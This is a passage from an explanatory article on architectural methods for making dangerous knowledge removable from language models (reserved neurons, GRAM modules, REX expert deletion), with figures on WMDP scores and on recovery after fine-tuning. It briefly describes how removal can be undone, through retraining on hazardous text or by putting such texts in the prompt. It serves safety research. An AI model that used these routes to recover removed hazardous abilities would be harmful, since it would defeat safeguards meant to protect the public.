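A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the comparison with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. Masking took about as long to undo as the weak filter. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

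A user could also get around the removal without retraining the model, by putting biology texts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

### Reserved neurons and quantisation groups

In their appendix, Shilov and colleagues define the reserved neurons as the first 64 in each layer, so they are adjacent. In W_down, the first ordinary group of 128 in each row would contain 64 reserved neurons and 64 others. Groups of 32 or 16 would each contain only reserved neurons or only others, as would groups of 128 if the developer reserved a multiple of 128 neurons. In the version with 256 reserved neurons, those neurons would fill exactly two groups of 128 in each row.

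A developer who chooses the neurons in advance can easily avoid interleaving. Interleaving also matters less, because the developer can cut the reserved rows and columns out of the matrices before quantising the rest.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) deliberately scatter the removable neurons. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined a pseudo-random set of 100 neurons from the pool, which were active whenever the model trained on that article. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained, much like retraining without the article.

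At this density, about 80% of the pool's 128-neuron groups would contain at least one of a given article's neurons. That doesn't matter while software switches neurons on and off as the model runs. Permanent deletion is more of a problem because the articles share the pool. If their sets of neurons are independent, erasing 55 articles would delete about half of the pool's neurons. Scattered sets suit millions of small sources, but a contiguous reserve is better for one broad subject.

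### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues measured only text prediction, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module of neurons to each feed-forward block for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had 640 neurons per layer, alongside 6,400 general ones.

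Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method as freezing the general weights whenever the model learns from one of these subjects, but the 800-million-weight experiment froze them only about half the time. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, never freezing the general weights improved performance on the topics the model was meant to keep but made the other topics much harder to remove.

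Deleting modules from the 800-million-weight model worked about as well as filtering, and a single training run produced a model for every combination of subjects. Training a model on filtered data and then adding each subject with a LoRA adapter was simpler and did about equally well. GRAM had a clear advantage when half of the training text had no labels. After deletion, a model with 400 million weights was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering or LoRA, the figure was 85%.

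As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, their performance on the removed subjects fell further below that of an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note, however, that larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. A larger model with its virology module deleted may therefore perform better on virology than a small model that has kept its module. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

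The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, or just over 1% of the training text on that subject. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens to restore biology. Roland and colleagues also measured only text prediction, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

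### Adding a removable part to an existing model

These methods require the developer to choose the subjects before training and to have labels for at least some of the text. They can't remove an ability that becomes worrying only after training. Using them for part of the training may still make later removal easier. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used Selective Gradient Masking for only a fraction of the training steps, producing models in which biology was separate from other subjects to varying degrees. According to its title, unlearning does more unintended damage where subjects are more entangled.

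Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the masking rules to finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the router favours most for hazardous text compared with general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
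2. Train the model further. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text runs without them and changes only the old ones. The router learns from both, with extra penalties that steer hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to the remaining ones.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Jin and colleagues report that MMLU changed by less than 3 points, but their baseline is the model just before the deletion. Compared with the original model, MMLU fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the three models they tested, between 57% and 75% of the MMLU loss came from biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions.

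In at least one model, Intern-S2, the final round of RMU caused much of the drop in the biology score. Deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of random experts instead left the score at 78.9%, so the choice of experts mattered. Putting the new experts back after RMU raised the score to 61.9%, which suggests that they held much of the knowledge.

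Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that contained no life-science material. The table shows the biology scores before and after, with RMU applied to the original model for comparison.

| Model | REX before | REX after | RMU before | RMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
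| Gemma 4 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Far more of REX's removal lasted through fine-tuning, but the comparison was tilted in its favour. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning so that they could absorb hazardous knowledge, then deleted them again before the test. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but anyone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without those experts, so any hazardous knowledge the model regains will stay in its remaining weights.
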